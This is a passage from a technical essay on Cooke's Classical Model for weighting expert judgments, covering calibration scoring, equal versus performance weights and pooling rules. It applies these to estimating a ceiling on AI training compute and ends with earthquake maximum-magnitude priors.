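I = 2 × 0.1 ln(0.1/0.05) + 2 × 0.4 ln(0.4/0.45) = 0.044

so 2N·I is 0.89 and A's accuracy is 0.83. For expert B the counts are 3, 2, 2 and 3, which gives I = 0.751, 2N·I = 15.0 and an accuracy of 0.0018.

No expert can score higher than A on ten questions, because a perfect match would need half a true answer in each outer interval. Hanea and Nane (2021), in *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model*, note that a perfect score of 1 requires at least 20 questions. Most experts score low. B's 90% ranges contained four of the ten true answers, which is about the rate McKenzie and colleagues found. Calleo (2026), in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, rescored 453 experts from 45 published studies and found that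 75% had an accuracy below 0.05.

### Fit and closeness to the truth

The score depends only on which interval each true answer falls into, not on how far the expert's median was from the truth. The table shows the accuracy for several results on ten questions.

| True answers in the four intervals | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 1, 4, 4, 1 (expert A) | 0.83 |
| 0, 5, 5, 0 | 0.55 |
| 1, 6, 2, 1 | 0.39 |
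| 2, 3, 4, 1 | 0.31 |
| 2, 3, 3, 2 | 0.10 |
| 3, 2, 2, 3 (expert B) | 0.0018 |
| 0, 10, 0, 0 | 0.0012 |

An expert whose medians are all 1% too high could get the result in the last row and score below B. An expert whose medians are all off by a factor of ten, half too high and half too low, could match A by giving suitably wide ranges.

*TU Delft expert judgment data base* (Cooke and Goossens, 2008) describes a study of Dutch office rents in which the equal-weight combination had medians slightly closer to the true rents than the performance-weighted combination did. But only 4 of the 16 true rents were above the equal-weight medians, so that combination scored 0.06 for accuracy, compared with 0.33 for the performance-weighted one.

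One reason for ignoring distance is that seed questions come in different units. Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, ask how to add an error of 10^9 bacterial colonies to an error of 25 micrograms of nitrogen per litre. Ranking the experts' medians by closeness on each question would avoid the problem, but they object that such scores depend strongly on the size of the panel. Cooke (2008), in *Response to discussants*, reports that an early experiment with a unit-free score for closeness produced a combination that had better medians but did less well on statistical accuracy and information.

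Fit seems the better test for estimates of a ceiling. A forecaster needs the probability that the ceiling is below the compute some milestone requires, and an expert whose medians are good but whose ranges are far too narrow will get that probability badly wrong.

### Information and weights

An expert could get good accuracy by giving very wide ranges, so the classical model also scores how concentrated the distributions are. The analyst compares each distribution with a flat one over the same extended range that Cooke's method uses for the tails, with the usual 10% at each end. If r is the share of that range that an interval covers, on a log scale for quantities such as compute, the information on that question is

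Σ p ln(p/r)

The information score is the average of this over the seed questions. An expert whose distribution is flat across the whole range scores zero.

Among 322 experts in older studies, Hanea and Nane found information scores between 0.25 and 3.81, half of them above 1.47. Halving the distances between an expert's quantiles adds about 0.6 to the score. A high score doesn't always mean a narrow range. On a scale from 0 to 100, an expert who gives quantiles of 15, 17 and 75 scores 1.15, about the same as one who gives 40, 50 and 60, because the first expert puts 45% of the probability between 15 and 17.

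An expert's weight before scaling is

w = accuracy × information, if accuracy is at least α, and 0 otherwise

where α is the cut-off. The analyst then divides each weight by the total so that they add up to 1. Suppose A's information score is 1 and B's is 2. The products are 0.83 and 0.0036, so without a cut-off B gets 0.4% of the weight despite being twice as informative. This is typical, since Cooke says that information usually varies by less than a factor of three within a panel, while accuracy varies by several orders of magnitude. Information therefore matters mainly between experts of similar accuracy.

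These are global weights, which stay the same for every question. Item weights replace the expert's average information score with their information score on the question at hand, so an expert can reduce their influence on an unfamiliar question by giving a wide range. According to Colson and Cooke, item weights are used most often.

### The two experts on an AI ceiling

Suppose A and B also estimate the largest feasible training run. A gives 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles of 10^28, 10^30 and 10^33 FLOP. B is more confident and expects a lower limit, with quantiles of 10^28.5, 10^29 and 10^29.5. The extended range runs from 10^27.5 to 10^33.5.

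The analyst combines the experts' estimates in a linear pool, a weighted average of the probabilities they give to each possible value. Expert A gives a 35% chance that the ceiling is above 10^31 FLOP, and Expert B gives 3%. With equal weights, the pooled probability is 19%.

| Weights | B's share | 5% quantile | Median | 95% quantile | Chance of a ceiling above 10^31 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
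| Equal | 50% | 10^28.1 | 10^29.2 | 10^32.7 | 19% |
| Global, no cut-off | 0.4% | 10^28.0 | 10^30.0 | 10^33.0 | 35% |
| Item, no cut-off | 7% | 10^28.0 | 10^29.8 | 10^33.0 | 33% |
| Global or item, cut-off above 0.0018 | 0% | 10^28.0 | 10^30.0 | 10^33.0 | 35% |

So if a milestone needs 10^31 FLOP, performance weights nearly double the chance that the ceiling allows it.

Item weights give B 7% of the weight because A's distribution is almost flat across the range, so A's information on this question is only 0.04, compared with 1.33 for B. If both experts had an accuracy of 0.83, item weights would give B 97% and cut the chance of a ceiling above 10^31 FLOP to 4%. Item weights work well if experts are more confident only where they know more, a condition Cooke acknowledges. Global weights seem safer for a ceiling, because under item weights an expert who admits to not knowing the limit loses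 most of the influence to anyone who claims to know it.

### The cut-off and honest answers

Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a scoring rule strictly proper if forecasters get their best expected score only by reporting what they believe. The classical model is designed to have this property in the long run, partly through its cut-off.

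Accuracy can't exceed 1, but information has no upper limit, since an expert can always move the quantiles closer together. Without a cut-off, enough extra information could in principle make up for any loss of accuracy. In the example, B would need about 460 times A's information to match A's weight. That would take more than 700 halvings of B's ranges, even if B's accuracy fell no further, so the danger is theoretical. With a cut-off of 0.05, B would get no weight, however narrow the ranges.

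Cooke's proof assumes a positive cut-off and an information score that stays between two fixed positive values. As the number of questions grows, the observed shares approach the true frequencies, so an expert who misstates the probabilities almost certainly falls below the cut-off and gets no weight. An honest expert with accurate probabilities still passes a cut-off of 0.05 about 95% of the time.

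The proof doesn't determine how high the cut-off should be, so the analyst chooses it by trial. The analyst only needs to try the experts' own accuracy scores, because the set of included experts changes only when the cut-off passes one of them. For each cut-off, the analyst forms the linear pool and scores it on the seed questions as if it were another expert, then keeps the cut-off that gives the highest product of accuracy and information. Cooke credits this idea to Simon French. Willy Aspinall, who has run many of these studies, prefers a cut-off low enough to give every expert some weight. Cooke considers that "not really consistent with the scoring rule philosophy" but says it has worked well.

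Clemen (2008), in *Comment on Cooke's classical method*, asks whether the weights encourage honesty about each variable. They don't guarantee it, because the theory covers only average probabilities over many questions. Suppose an expert knows only rough outer limits for 20 quantities. The expert could put all three quantiles too high on one question and all three too low on another. On nine of the others, the expert sets the 5% quantile below the lower limit and the median above the upper one. On the last nine, the expert sets the median below the lower limit and the 95% quantile above the upper one. The counts of true values in the four ranges set by the quantiles are then 1, 9, 9 and 1, which gives a perfect accuracy score. The formula would miss the problem, but a facilitator would notice such absurd answers in the interview, and Cooke and Goossens say that studies always record the experts'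 reasoning.

Cooke does not score each question separately because doing so can give a better score to a forecaster whose probabilities are badly wrong. In his example, two forecasters each state the probability of rain on 1,000 days, using 5%, 15% and so on up to 95% for 100 days each. For the first forecaster, it rains exactly as often as predicted. For the second, it never rains when the forecast is below 50% and always rains when it is above. The quadratic rule, a common strictly proper rule, gives the second forecaster the better score, 0.835 against 0.665.

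The example is less one-sided than Cooke suggests. Someone who takes an umbrella whenever the forecast is above 50% would be right every day with the second forecaster and wrong on 250 days with the first. But a simulation of AI progress uses the probabilities themselves, so events given a 5% probability need to happen about 5% of the time. Cooke's choice is reasonable for that purpose.

### Noise from a few seed questions

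With ten questions, a single answer can change an expert's score a lot. If one true answer had fallen just below A's 5% quantile instead of just above it, the counts would have been 2, 3, 4 and 1, and A's accuracy would have dropped from 0.83 to 0.31. Hanea and Nane give an example in which getting four medians exactly right lowers an expert's score to 0.39. The formula counts a true answer equal to the median as below it, so the counts become 1, 6, 2 and 1.

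The chi-square curve is also a poor approximation with so few questions. A common rule of thumb is that each interval should have at least five expected answers, which would take 100 seed questions. With ten questions, the expected number in each outer interval is half an answer. Cooke says that ten questions are enough to identify only gross differences between experts.

More questions make it easier to tell good experts from bad ones. In Calleo's simulations with 30 independent questions, experts whose ranges were half the correct width scored below 0.05 in 96% of cases. Experts whose ranges were 80% of the correct width scored that low in only 23%. *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement* (2026), which applies Cooke's weights to panels of language models, finds that a small seed set is useful but that more questions make the estimates steadier.

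Two good experts can still get very different scores by chance, however many questions they answer. With many independent questions, whether 50 or 500, the accuracy score of an expert with perfect probabilities is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. If two such experts' scores vary independently, there is a 50% chance that one is at least twice the other, and a 10% chance that one is at least ten times the other. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) cites a related objection from Bolger and Rowe, that the weights are themselves uncertain, a problem equal weights avoid.

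The usual reply is that real experts differ by far more than this. In 33 studies done after 2006, the best expert's accuracy was typically 890,000 times the worst expert's, according to Colson and Cooke. Noise of a factor of ten can't hide a gap that large, but it can easily determine which of two decent experts dominates the result. So Hanea and Nane warn against reading much into differences between scores above about 0.05. They recommend at least 15 seed questions for a workshop that lasts a day or more and has up to 35 other questions.

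Analysts can check for this problem by dropping one seed question at a time and recalculating. Cooke says the combination's accuracy often changes by a factor of two or three when there are ten questions. For 8 of the 16 questions in the office-rent study, dropping that question alone changed the combined distribution about as much as the experts differed from each other. With all 16 questions, one portfolio manager had all the weight. Adding a particular colleague would have improved the combination, but another expert ranked between them in accuracy, and a cut-off that includes one expert must also include everyone more accurate. Dropping one of those eight questions moved the colleague above that expert, so the colleague was included.

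### When one expert gets all the weight

Choosing the cut-off by trial often leaves a single expert, as it did in 15 of the 45 studies that Cooke and Goossens reviewed. Clients object to paying for a panel and getting one person's opinion. Cooke and Goossens suggest replying that the excluded experts' knowledge "was already contributed by other experts".

Experts with zero weight can still affect the result, because their quantiles help to set the range for each question. In a study of ice sheets, only two experts had positive weight, but removing a third, whose weight was zero, from the panel reduced the combination's accuracy from 0.7 to 0.3. However, an expert who only helps to set the range does not have their view represented. In the example, B thinks the ceiling is almost certainly below 10^30 FLOP, while A gives that only a 50% chance. Excluding B removes this disagreement from the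 result. B's seed answers are a good reason to distrust how narrow B's range is, but they are much weaker evidence that B's argument for a low ceiling is wrong.

The best-scoring expert may still be inaccurate. In one study of political violence, all 15 experts who answered every seed question had an accuracy below 0.001, yet the procedure gave 98% of the weight to one of them. Hanea and Nane think equal weights are probably a much better choice when everyone does badly. Cooke and Goossens also see no scientific objection to equal weights if the resulting combination is acceptably accurate. Whether performance weights usually do better has to be tested on new questions, because a cut-off chosen to suit the seed questions will look good on those questions.

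### How the score depends on the number of questions

Because the formula multiplies I by 2N, the same observed shares give a lower accuracy when there are more questions. An expert with shares of 20%, 30%, 30% and 20% scores 0.10 on 10 questions, 0.006 on 20 and 0.0003 on 30. This is sensible for a measure of evidence, since a pattern that could be bad luck over 10 questions is unlikely to be luck over 30. But it means that accuracies from studies with different numbers of questions aren't directly comparable. To compare two studies, Cooke uses the smaller number of questions as N for both and leaves the shares unchanged.

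Everyone on a panel normally answers the same questions, so the number of questions doesn't change the order of their accuracy scores, though it does change their weights. If A and B had the same shares on 20 questions as on 10, the ratio of their accuracy scores would rise from about 460 to more than 400,000.

More seriously, N may overstate how much evidence there is. Suppose an expert gives sound distributions for economic growth in ten countries, and then a world recession pushes all ten results below the medians but above the 5% quantiles. The expert scores 0.0012 because of one surprise. Cooke treats independence as something the client wants, namely experts who don't need to learn from their misses during the elicitation. Calleo answers that even an ideal expert, whose probabilities for each question are exactly right, will have correlated misses if the questions share a cause.

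In Calleo's simulations, 3% of experts with perfect probabilities scored below 0.05 on ten independent questions. With ten strongly related questions, 14% did, and with 100 such questions, 68% did. Adding related questions can't fix this, because if every pair has a correlation of at least 0.25, they carry no more information than about 15 independent ones, however many there are. Calleo estimates that the 18 to 21 seed questions in each of three real studies carried as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones, though the estimates depend on how one models the relationship between questions.

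Calleo's simplest correction replaces N with this effective number. If the effective number were half the actual one in all 45 published studies, the share of experts with an accuracy below 0.05 would fall from 75% to 53%, but the expert with the most weight would change in only 9% of the studies. The correction didn't improve predictions in the simulations, because scores that are too low for everyone still reduce the worst experts' weights the most. The correction matters more when a forecaster uses a threshold such as 0.05 to decide whether an expert is reliable. Seed questions about AI chips, data centres and training runs would all depend partly on how much companies invest in AI, so a single unexpected boom could make a panel's experts fail that test together.

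## Whether performance weights beat equal weights

Performance weights take extra work, because the analyst has to find seed questions and score every expert. That work is worthwhile only if the weighted combination beats a plain average on questions that were not used to set the weights. Analysts can seldom check this directly, because they consult experts mainly about quantities that nobody will measure soon. Instead they use cross-validation, fitting the weights on some of the seed questions (the training set) and scoring the combination on the rest (the test set). A typical study has only about ten seed questions, which is too few to do both well.

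### The first tests

Cooke and Goossens made the first large comparison of performance weights and equal weights in 2008, using 45 studies. As *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) recounts, performance weights scored higher in 44 of them. In 27 studies, performance weights scored higher than both equal weights and a third scheme that gave all the weight to the best expert. But Cooke and Goossens tested the weights on the same questions used to set them, and with the same measure, the product of accuracy and information. Colson and Cooke's later collection of 33 studies suggests how much reusing the questions favors performance weights. They typically scored 3.4 times as high as equal weights on the questions used to set them, and 1.4 times as high on questions held back for testing.

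In 2008, Clemen tested how well performance weights predict the answers to new questions. He removed one seed question at a time, recalculated the weights and used them to predict the missing answer. Performance weights beat equal weights in 9 of 14 studies. If the two methods were equally good, performance weights would still win at least 9 about one time in five, so this is weak evidence either way.

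Cooke checked half of Clemen's results, confirmed them, and replied with a different test. He took 13 studies with at least 16 seed questions, split the questions in half, and used each half to predict the other. Performance weights beat equal weights in 20 of the 26 runs. He puts the probability of this happening by chance at 0.0012, but he treats the two runs from each study as independent.

Cooke (2013) also argued, in *Validating Expert Judgment with the Classical Model*, that leaving out one question at a time is biased against performance weights. In Cooke's example, two experts predict coin tosses. One gives heads an 80% chance and the other gives it 20%. After five heads and five tails, both have predicted equally well, so they get equal weights and the combined forecast is 50%. If the analyst removes one tail, the first expert gets four times the weight of the second, and the forecast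 for heads rises to 68%, which leaves only 32% for the removed tail. Repeating this for each of the ten tosses makes the combination's likelihood about 87 times lower than it should be.

The example is less damaging than it seems, because it assumes exactly five heads and five tails. If we score each forecast by the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened, and average over all the ways ten tosses of a fair coin can fall, leaving one out gives the same score as predicting a new toss from nine old ones. The objection may be stronger for the classical model's accuracy score, which is calculated from all the answers together. The weights can also be unstable. In one study of atmospheric dispersion with 23 seed questions, one expert's share of the weight ranged from 41% to 100% depending on which question was removed.

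Lin and Cheng (2009), in *The reliability of aggregated probability judgments obtained through Cooke's classical model*, also left out one question at a time. According to Colson and Cooke, Lin and Cheng found performance weights significantly better than equal weights across 28 studies in 2008, but found no significant difference across 40 studies in 2009. Colson and Cooke distrust both results because the scores differ widely from those in the original studies, which may be due to errors in Lin and Cheng's program.

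### Larger tests

Eggstaff, Mazzuchi and Sarkani tried every possible split of the seed questions. A study with 10 questions has 1,022 splits, and one with 17 has 131,070. Performance weights did better than equal weights in 45 of 62 studies, and Cooke puts their typical score at 2.46 times that of equal weights. Some of the 62 were parts of larger studies with the same experts. Colson and Cooke removed these, along with the studies that also appeared in their own collection, and found that performance weights did better in 31 of the remaining 40.

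Colson and Cooke then applied a corrected version of Eggstaff's program to their 33 studies, all conducted between 2006 and 2015. They preferred to train on 80% of the questions, because weights based on fewer questions are unstable and often differ from the weights in the full study. Performance weights won in 26 of the 33. The strength of this result depends on the choice of 80%:

| Share of questions used for training | Studies won by performance weights, of 33 | Probability of at least this many wins by chance | Typical score relative to equal weights |
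|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 19 | 0.24 | 1.25 |
| 50% | 22 | 0.04 | 1.28 |
| 80% | 26 | 0.001 | 1.44 |
| All sizes combined | 23 | 0.018 | 1.32 |

In 2013 Cooke recommended training on less than half of the questions and keeping at least eight for the test. Performance weights have a higher typical score than equal weights under either recommendation, but the evidence for this is much stronger with large training sets.

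Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, extended the test to 49 studies, with 530 experts and 580 seed questions. They again trained on 80% of the questions, and performance weights beat equal weights in 42 studies. If the two methods were equally good, the probability of so many wins would be about 1 in 5 million. The 49 studies include Colson and Cooke's 33, so this is an update of the earlier result, not an independent replication.

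### Narrower ranges at the cost of accuracy

In the 49 studies, performance weights typically scored 1.63 times as high as equal weights, but their mean statistical accuracy on the test questions was lower, at 0.43 against 0.54. They scored higher because their distributions were about twice as informative. Cooke and colleagues say that doubling the information score corresponds roughly to halving the width of the 90% range.

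They regard the loss of accuracy as modest. But studies average only 12 seed questions, so a test set usually has two or three, and with so few, even severe overconfidence lowers the accuracy score only slightly. On two questions, the formula for statistical accuracy gives an average score of 0.56 if the probabilities are perfect, and 0.33 if the 90% ranges contain the truth only 60% of the time. The perfect combination's accuracy score is therefore only 1.7 times as high, and an overconfident combination with twice the information would beat it overall. On ten questions, the averages in Cooke's 2013 simulations are 0.44 and 0.13, so doubling the information would no longer be enough.

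The calculation above shows that small test sets favour whichever method gives narrower ranges. This contradicts Colson and Cooke's argument that small test sets weaken the accuracy test equally for both methods and so don't affect the ratio of their scores. Larger test sets would avoid the problem, but they leave fewer questions for setting the weights.

If misses are equally common on both sides, 90% ranges that contain the truth about 75% of the time would be expected to produce a mean accuracy of 0.43 on two questions. A ceiling would then have about a 12% chance of lying above the stated 95% quantile, when it should have 5%. These figures are rough, because test sets vary in size and some of the shortfall may come from badly placed medians.

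The existing studies also can't settle how large the loss of accuracy is. Cooke calculated in 2013 that it would take about 90 studies with ten seed questions each to distinguish reliably between 90% ranges that contain the truth 90% of the time and ranges that contain it 80% of the time. He considered this the typical gap between the two weighting methods. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* cites Bolger and Rowe's similar warning that detecting a difference of 0.1 in calibration would take 1,546 judgments.

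The advantage also varies between panels. In studies where performance weighting gave one expert all the weight, its typical score was 2.0 times that of equal weights, compared with 1.4 in the other studies. Part of this difference probably arises because averaging experts who disagree produces a wider distribution than a single expert's. The best expert's accuracy also matters. The ratio was 2.1 when that accuracy was above 0.5 and 1.2 when it was below.

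Cross-validation tests the weighting procedure, not the particular weights a client ends up with. In one ice-sheet study, each of seven experts had all the weight in some splits and none in others. *Shrinking the Variance in Experts' "Classical" Weights Used in Expert Judgment Aggregation* (Dharmarathne, Nane and colleagues, 2023) addresses this instability.

### Whether skill persists

Performance weights make sense only if experts differ in some lasting way. Cooke and colleagues tested this by shuffling answers within each panel. For a panel of 15, they created 15 artificial experts and, for each question, randomly assigned the real experts' answers to them, one to each. If luck explains the differences between the real experts, the real panel should look like a typical shuffled one.

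Cooke and colleagues shuffled each of the 49 panels 1,000 times. The average accuracy of the real experts was above the median of the shuffled panels in 42 studies and above the 95th percentile in 20, where only two or three would be expected by chance. The best experts were better, and the worst were worse, than shuffling would produce. The researchers estimate that luck could explain the differences in about a fifth of the studies.

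This is good evidence that some people consistently give better ranges than others, at least within one set of questions. One likely reason is that people have stable habits, such as always giving ranges that are too narrow. These habits could well carry over to questions about AI ceilings, even if factual knowledge does not.

Ruling out luck as the explanation for differences in experts' scores doesn't show that performance weights beat equal weights, although Cooke and colleagues argue that it does. Experts can differ in skill, but ten questions can measure those differences too poorly to be useful. An average can also benefit from including weaker experts if their errors differ from those of the best one. The shuffling test supports the assumption behind performance weights, but only tests on new questions can show whether the weights help.

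### Averaging probabilities or quantiles

Both weighting methods usually combine the experts in a linear pool, which averages their probabilities. Many people average the experts' quantiles instead, often without realising that the method is different. Suppose one expert's 90% range is 0 to 1 and another's is 10 to 11. With equal weights, a linear pool puts most of its probability on those two ranges, while quantile averaging gives a 90% range of 5 to 6, which both experts consider very unlikely.

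For an AI ceiling, the two experts' ranges might be 10^28 to 10^29 FLOP and 10^32 to 10^33 FLOP. Quantile averaging, applied to the exponents, gives 10^30 to 10^31 FLOP. If a milestone needs 10^31.5 FLOP, the linear pool gives about a 50% chance that the ceiling allows it, while quantile averaging gives less than 5%.

Cooke (2022), in *Averaging quantiles, variance shrinkage, and overconfidence*, explains the problem in terms of variance, the square of the standard deviation. The variance of the quantile average never exceeds the average of the experts' own variances, however far apart the experts are. In a linear pool with equal weights, disagreement adds to the variance. For two experts with means μ₁ and μ₂ and standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂, it is

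(σ₁² + σ₂²)/2 + (μ₁ − μ₂)²/4

Quantile averaging discards the second term, the variance between the experts' mean exponents. If those means are four apart, that term alone gives a standard deviation of two orders of magnitude.

A test at the 5% level rejected quantile averaging as statistically inaccurate in 18 of Colson and Cooke's 33 studies. In the larger set of 49, Cooke found that quantile averaging failed in 28 studies and an equal-weight linear pool failed in 2. Performance weights failed in 3, but they were tested on the same questions used to set them.

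Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and Winkler argue for averaging quantiles in *Is It Better to Average Probabilities or Quantiles?* (2013). Averaging quantiles gives the same mean as averaging probabilities (the linear pool), but always a lower variance. It also did better on forecasts of economic growth and inflation from the Survey of Professional Forecasters, both when the linear pool was overconfident and when it was underconfident. These results needn't conflict with Cooke's. Economic forecasters work from much the same published data and get regular feedback, so their disagreements may be mostly noise, which averaging reduces. Experts on AI ceilings can disagree by several orders of magnitude because they have different theories of what will stop growth, so an average of their quantiles may not match any of their theories.

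A geometric pool of n equally weighted experts multiplies their probability densities, takes the nth root and rescales the result to a total probability of 1. Its main advantage is that it is "externally Bayesian", meaning that updating each expert's distribution on new evidence and then pooling gives the same result as pooling first and then updating. The linear pool with fixed weights lacks this property. But a geometric pool concentrates probability where the experts agree, so one expert who considers a value almost impossible can nearly rule it out for the whole panel.

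A similar rule for yes-or-no questions averages the logarithms of the odds. If one expert gives an event a 1% chance and another gives it 10%, this rule gives 3.2%, while averaging the probabilities gives 5.5%. The post *Average probabilities, not log odds* argues for averaging the probabilities when someone simply wants to trust an expert but doesn't know which one.

The next table applies all three rules, with equal weights, to experts A and B from the scoring example. A's 90% range was 10^28 to 10^33 FLOP, and B's was 10^28.5 to 10^29.5 FLOP.

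| Rule | 5% quantile | Median | 95% quantile | Chance of a ceiling above 10^31 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear pool | 10^28.1 | 10^29.2 | 10^32.7 | 19% |
| Geometric pool | 10^28.0 | 10^29.1 | 10^32.6 | 15% |
| Quantile averaging | 10^28.3 | 10^29.5 | 10^31.3 | 11% |

The choice of pooling rule also affects single-number forecasts. In a study of food-borne illness, 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 ground beef samples had tested positive for *Salmonella*. The true number was 200. The average of the experts' medians was 533, while the median of the linear pool was close to 200 with either performance weights or equal weights.

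Across 570 such predictions, Cooke and colleagues report that a linear pool improved on averaging the medians by 65% with performance weights and 46% with equal weights. These figures come from error ratios of 1.65 and 1.46, so the errors were about 39% and 32% smaller. Performance weights therefore reduced the error by only about 12% compared with equal weights, and apparently on the same questions that had set the weights. Most of the improvement came from pooling whole distributions instead of averaging medians. That improvement may be smaller for AI ceilings, because a forecaster would normally average exponents, and one very high answer distorts that average much less than an average of raw numbers.

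### Evidence from other researchers

Cooke or his co-authors produced most of the evidence in favour of performance weights. *Reconciliation of expert priors for quantities and events* (2023) re-analysed the 45 older studies with a different score, the logarithm of the probability density at the true value. It compared several ways of combining estimates with a Bayesian model that treats the experts' quantiles as data about a shared underlying distribution. The probability that the Bayesian model had a better mean score was 0.999 against equal weights, but only 0.66 against the classical model.

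This suggests that performance weights did better than equal weights, but the evidence is indirect. A probability near one half could mean that the classical model did nearly as well as the Bayesian one, or that its results varied too much to tell. The paper also examined 11 experts on dam erosion, whose equal-weighted combination scored better than any individual expert. The log score severely penalises an expert who gives almost no probability to the true value, so it favours combining several experts' views.

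Calleo simulated panels of eight experts who answered 20 seed questions, then tested the combinations on 40 new questions. The score penalised quantiles for being far from the truth as well as for having the wrong probabilities. Performance weights without a cut-off for excluding poor performers reduced the penalty by 16 to 19% compared with equal weights. When Calleo chose the cut-off to maximise the score on the seed questions, as the classical model usually does, the results ranged from 6% better than equal weights to 1% worse. That choice left most of the weight with one or two experts. The simulation supports giving poor performers less weight rather than excluding everyone below a cut-off.

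Covid-19 forecasts allow a test on questions that were soon settled, though with weights that differ from Cooke's. In *Chimeric forecasting* (2022), weights based on past performance improved a combination of computer models' forecasts of deaths in the United States. With missing forecasts treated the same way, they made a combination of human forecasts worse. For cases, performance weights and equal weights did about equally well. Filling in missing forecasts another way made performance weights helpful for human predictions of cases, so the result depends partly on how the analyst handles skipped questions.

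Whether performance weights beat equal weights also depends on the score used. *Continuous Distributions and Measures of Statistical Accuracy for Structured Expert Judgment* compares five measures of statistical accuracy, and performance weights do better than equal weights on four of them. The exception is the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which measures the distance between a whole distribution and the true value. The paper concludes that CRPS misses important biases. In *Scoring rules and performance, new analysis of expert judgment data*, Nane and Cooke propose a version of CRPS that doesn't depend on the question's units and allows an exact test of statistical accuracy.

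### Weights for an AI panel

For a panel on AI ceilings, the evidence supports the linear pool more clearly than it supports performance weights. Quantile averaging is riskiest when experts disagree strongly, because that is when a forecaster most needs to represent the disagreement. An organiser should therefore collect each expert's distribution, since a forecaster can't recover a linear pool from an averaged range.

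Equal weights are a reasonable starting point, since their accuracy held up well on new questions and a forecast that depends on extreme ceilings needs reliable tails. Performance weights help most when some experts do very badly. *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement* finds the same pattern in panels of language models, where equal averaging is competitive when every model is strong but fragile when some are unreliable.

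Performance weights don't always make the combined range narrower. With experts A and B, they nearly doubled the probability of a ceiling above 10^31 FLOP because they gave little weight to B's narrow range. B's accuracy score was so far below A's that the seed answers are a good reason to prefer the weighted result. With scores of 0.8 and 0.3, the seed answers would have been a poor reason to prefer either expert.

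A forecaster can run the model twice, once with equal weights and once with performance weights that have no cut-off. If the date or probability of a milestone hardly changes, the choice of weights doesn't matter for that forecast. If it changes a lot, the forecaster should report both results and say which experts account for the difference.

All the cross-validation studies test whether performance on some seed questions predicts performance on others from the same session. The seed questions had answers that somebody could look up or measure, while the ceiling on training compute may lie far outside anything yet observed. An expert who gives good ranges for next year's chip production may have no special insight into how far chips can eventually improve. Even if performance weights have a large advantage on seed questions, that advantage could therefore shrink when the panel estimates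 the ceiling.

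## What earthquake, rainfall and ice-sheet studies show about eliciting upper limits

Engineers who design dams and nuclear plants need to estimate the largest flood or earthquake that a structure might have to survive. This is harder than estimating the ordinary quantities most expert panels consider, such as office rents or infection rates, because at most sites nobody has ever observed such an extreme. A panel estimating upper limits for AI faces much the same problem.

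### A prior for the largest earthquake

To estimate the hazard at a site, engineers add up the shaking from every earthquake that could happen nearby, weighted by how often each size occurs. The sum needs an upper end, called the maximum magnitude. This is the largest earthquake that a given source could produce under present geological conditions. Magnitudes are logarithmic. The physical size of an earthquake is its seismic moment M₀, which grows with the area of fault that slips and the distance it slips, and

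M = ⅔ (log₁₀ M₀ − 9.1)

with M₀ in newton metres. One unit of magnitude is a factor of about 32 in moment, and two units are a factor of 1,000. An uncertainty of two units therefore corresponds to three orders of magnitude, which is typical of estimates for AI ceilings too.

Geologists can estimate the largest earthquake a mapped fault can produce from the fault's length. In the stable interiors of continents, however, they often can't tell which faults produce the earthquakes. *The Maximum Magnitude of Natural and Induced Earthquakes* (Bommer and Verdon, 2024) explains that analysts, including those who assess US nuclear sites, then use evidence from other regions. They use the distribution of the largest known earthquakes in stable regions around the world as a prior for the region of interest, then update it with that region's own record.

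The update relies on the Gutenberg–Richter rule, under which earthquakes typically become ten times rarer with each unit of magnitude. Suppose the region has had N earthquakes above some threshold m₀. If the true maximum is m, the likelihood of that record is proportional to

L(m) = (1 − 10^(−(m − m₀)))^(−N)

for any m at or above the largest earthquake observed, and zero for any m below it. Bommer and Verdon reproduce an example in which the largest observed earthquake is 5.3 and the record contains either 2 or 10 earthquakes between 4.5 and 5.3. The table applies the formula to that case, with the likelihood at 5.3 set to 1.

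| Possible maximum | Relative likelihood, 2 earthquakes | Relative likelihood, 10 earthquakes |
|---|---|---|
| 5.2 | 0 | 0 |
| 5.3 | 1 | 1 |
| 6.0 | 0.76 | 0.25 |
| 7.0 | 0.71 | 0.18 |
| 8.0 | 0.71 | 0.18 |

A record of ten earthquakes is fairly strong evidence against a maximum magnitude far above 5.3, while a record of two is almost no evidence against it. Neither record can distinguish a maximum of 7 from a maximum of 8. The data determine the lower end of the distribution, but the shape of the upper tail comes almost entirely from the prior.

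A forecaster could build a prior for the compute ceiling in the same way, starting at the largest training run so far, but the data would update it much less. Any of the ten earthquakes could have been larger than 5.3, so the fact that none was is some evidence for a lower limit. Developers, however, choose the size of their training runs and increase it every few months, so the lack of a 10^29 FLOP run so far is no evidence that one will be impossible in 2035. The likelihood for AI is therefore close to flat above the largest run, and the resulting estimate depends almost entirely on the prior. There is also no obvious counterpart to the world's other stable regions, since few technologies resemble AI closely enough for their limits to serve as a sample.

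Bommer and Verdon criticise common choices at both ends of the distribution. At the lower end, some analysts include only large values. If the biggest earthquake on record is magnitude 5.0 and an analyst allows only maxima of 6.8, 7.0 and 7.2, the analyst is treating it as certain that the region can produce earthquakes far larger than any recorded there. An AI forecaster would make the same mistake by putting the 5% quantile for the ceiling several orders of magnitude above today's runs because nobody expects growth to stop soon. Bommer and Verdon recommend a distribution that starts just above the observed maximum and extends to the largest physically possible event.

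One suggested check on the upper end is to draw the fault rupture that a given magnitude would require. The largest ruptures are often longer than the region they are supposed to occur in. If geologists could not have overlooked a fault of that size, the magnitude doesn't belong in the distribution. Calculating that a run of 10^33 FLOP would need hundreds of terawatts on present hardware is the same kind of check.

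In hazard estimates for natural earthquakes, choosing one large maximum magnitude over another usually makes little difference. The biggest earthquakes are so rare that they add little to the total hazard, and once an earthquake is large, shaking near the fault grows only slowly with magnitude. A ceiling matters more in an AI forecast, because a quantity that grows fourfold each year can reach it within the forecast period, while earthquakes may approach their maximum only once in 10,000 years.

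### The Groningen panels

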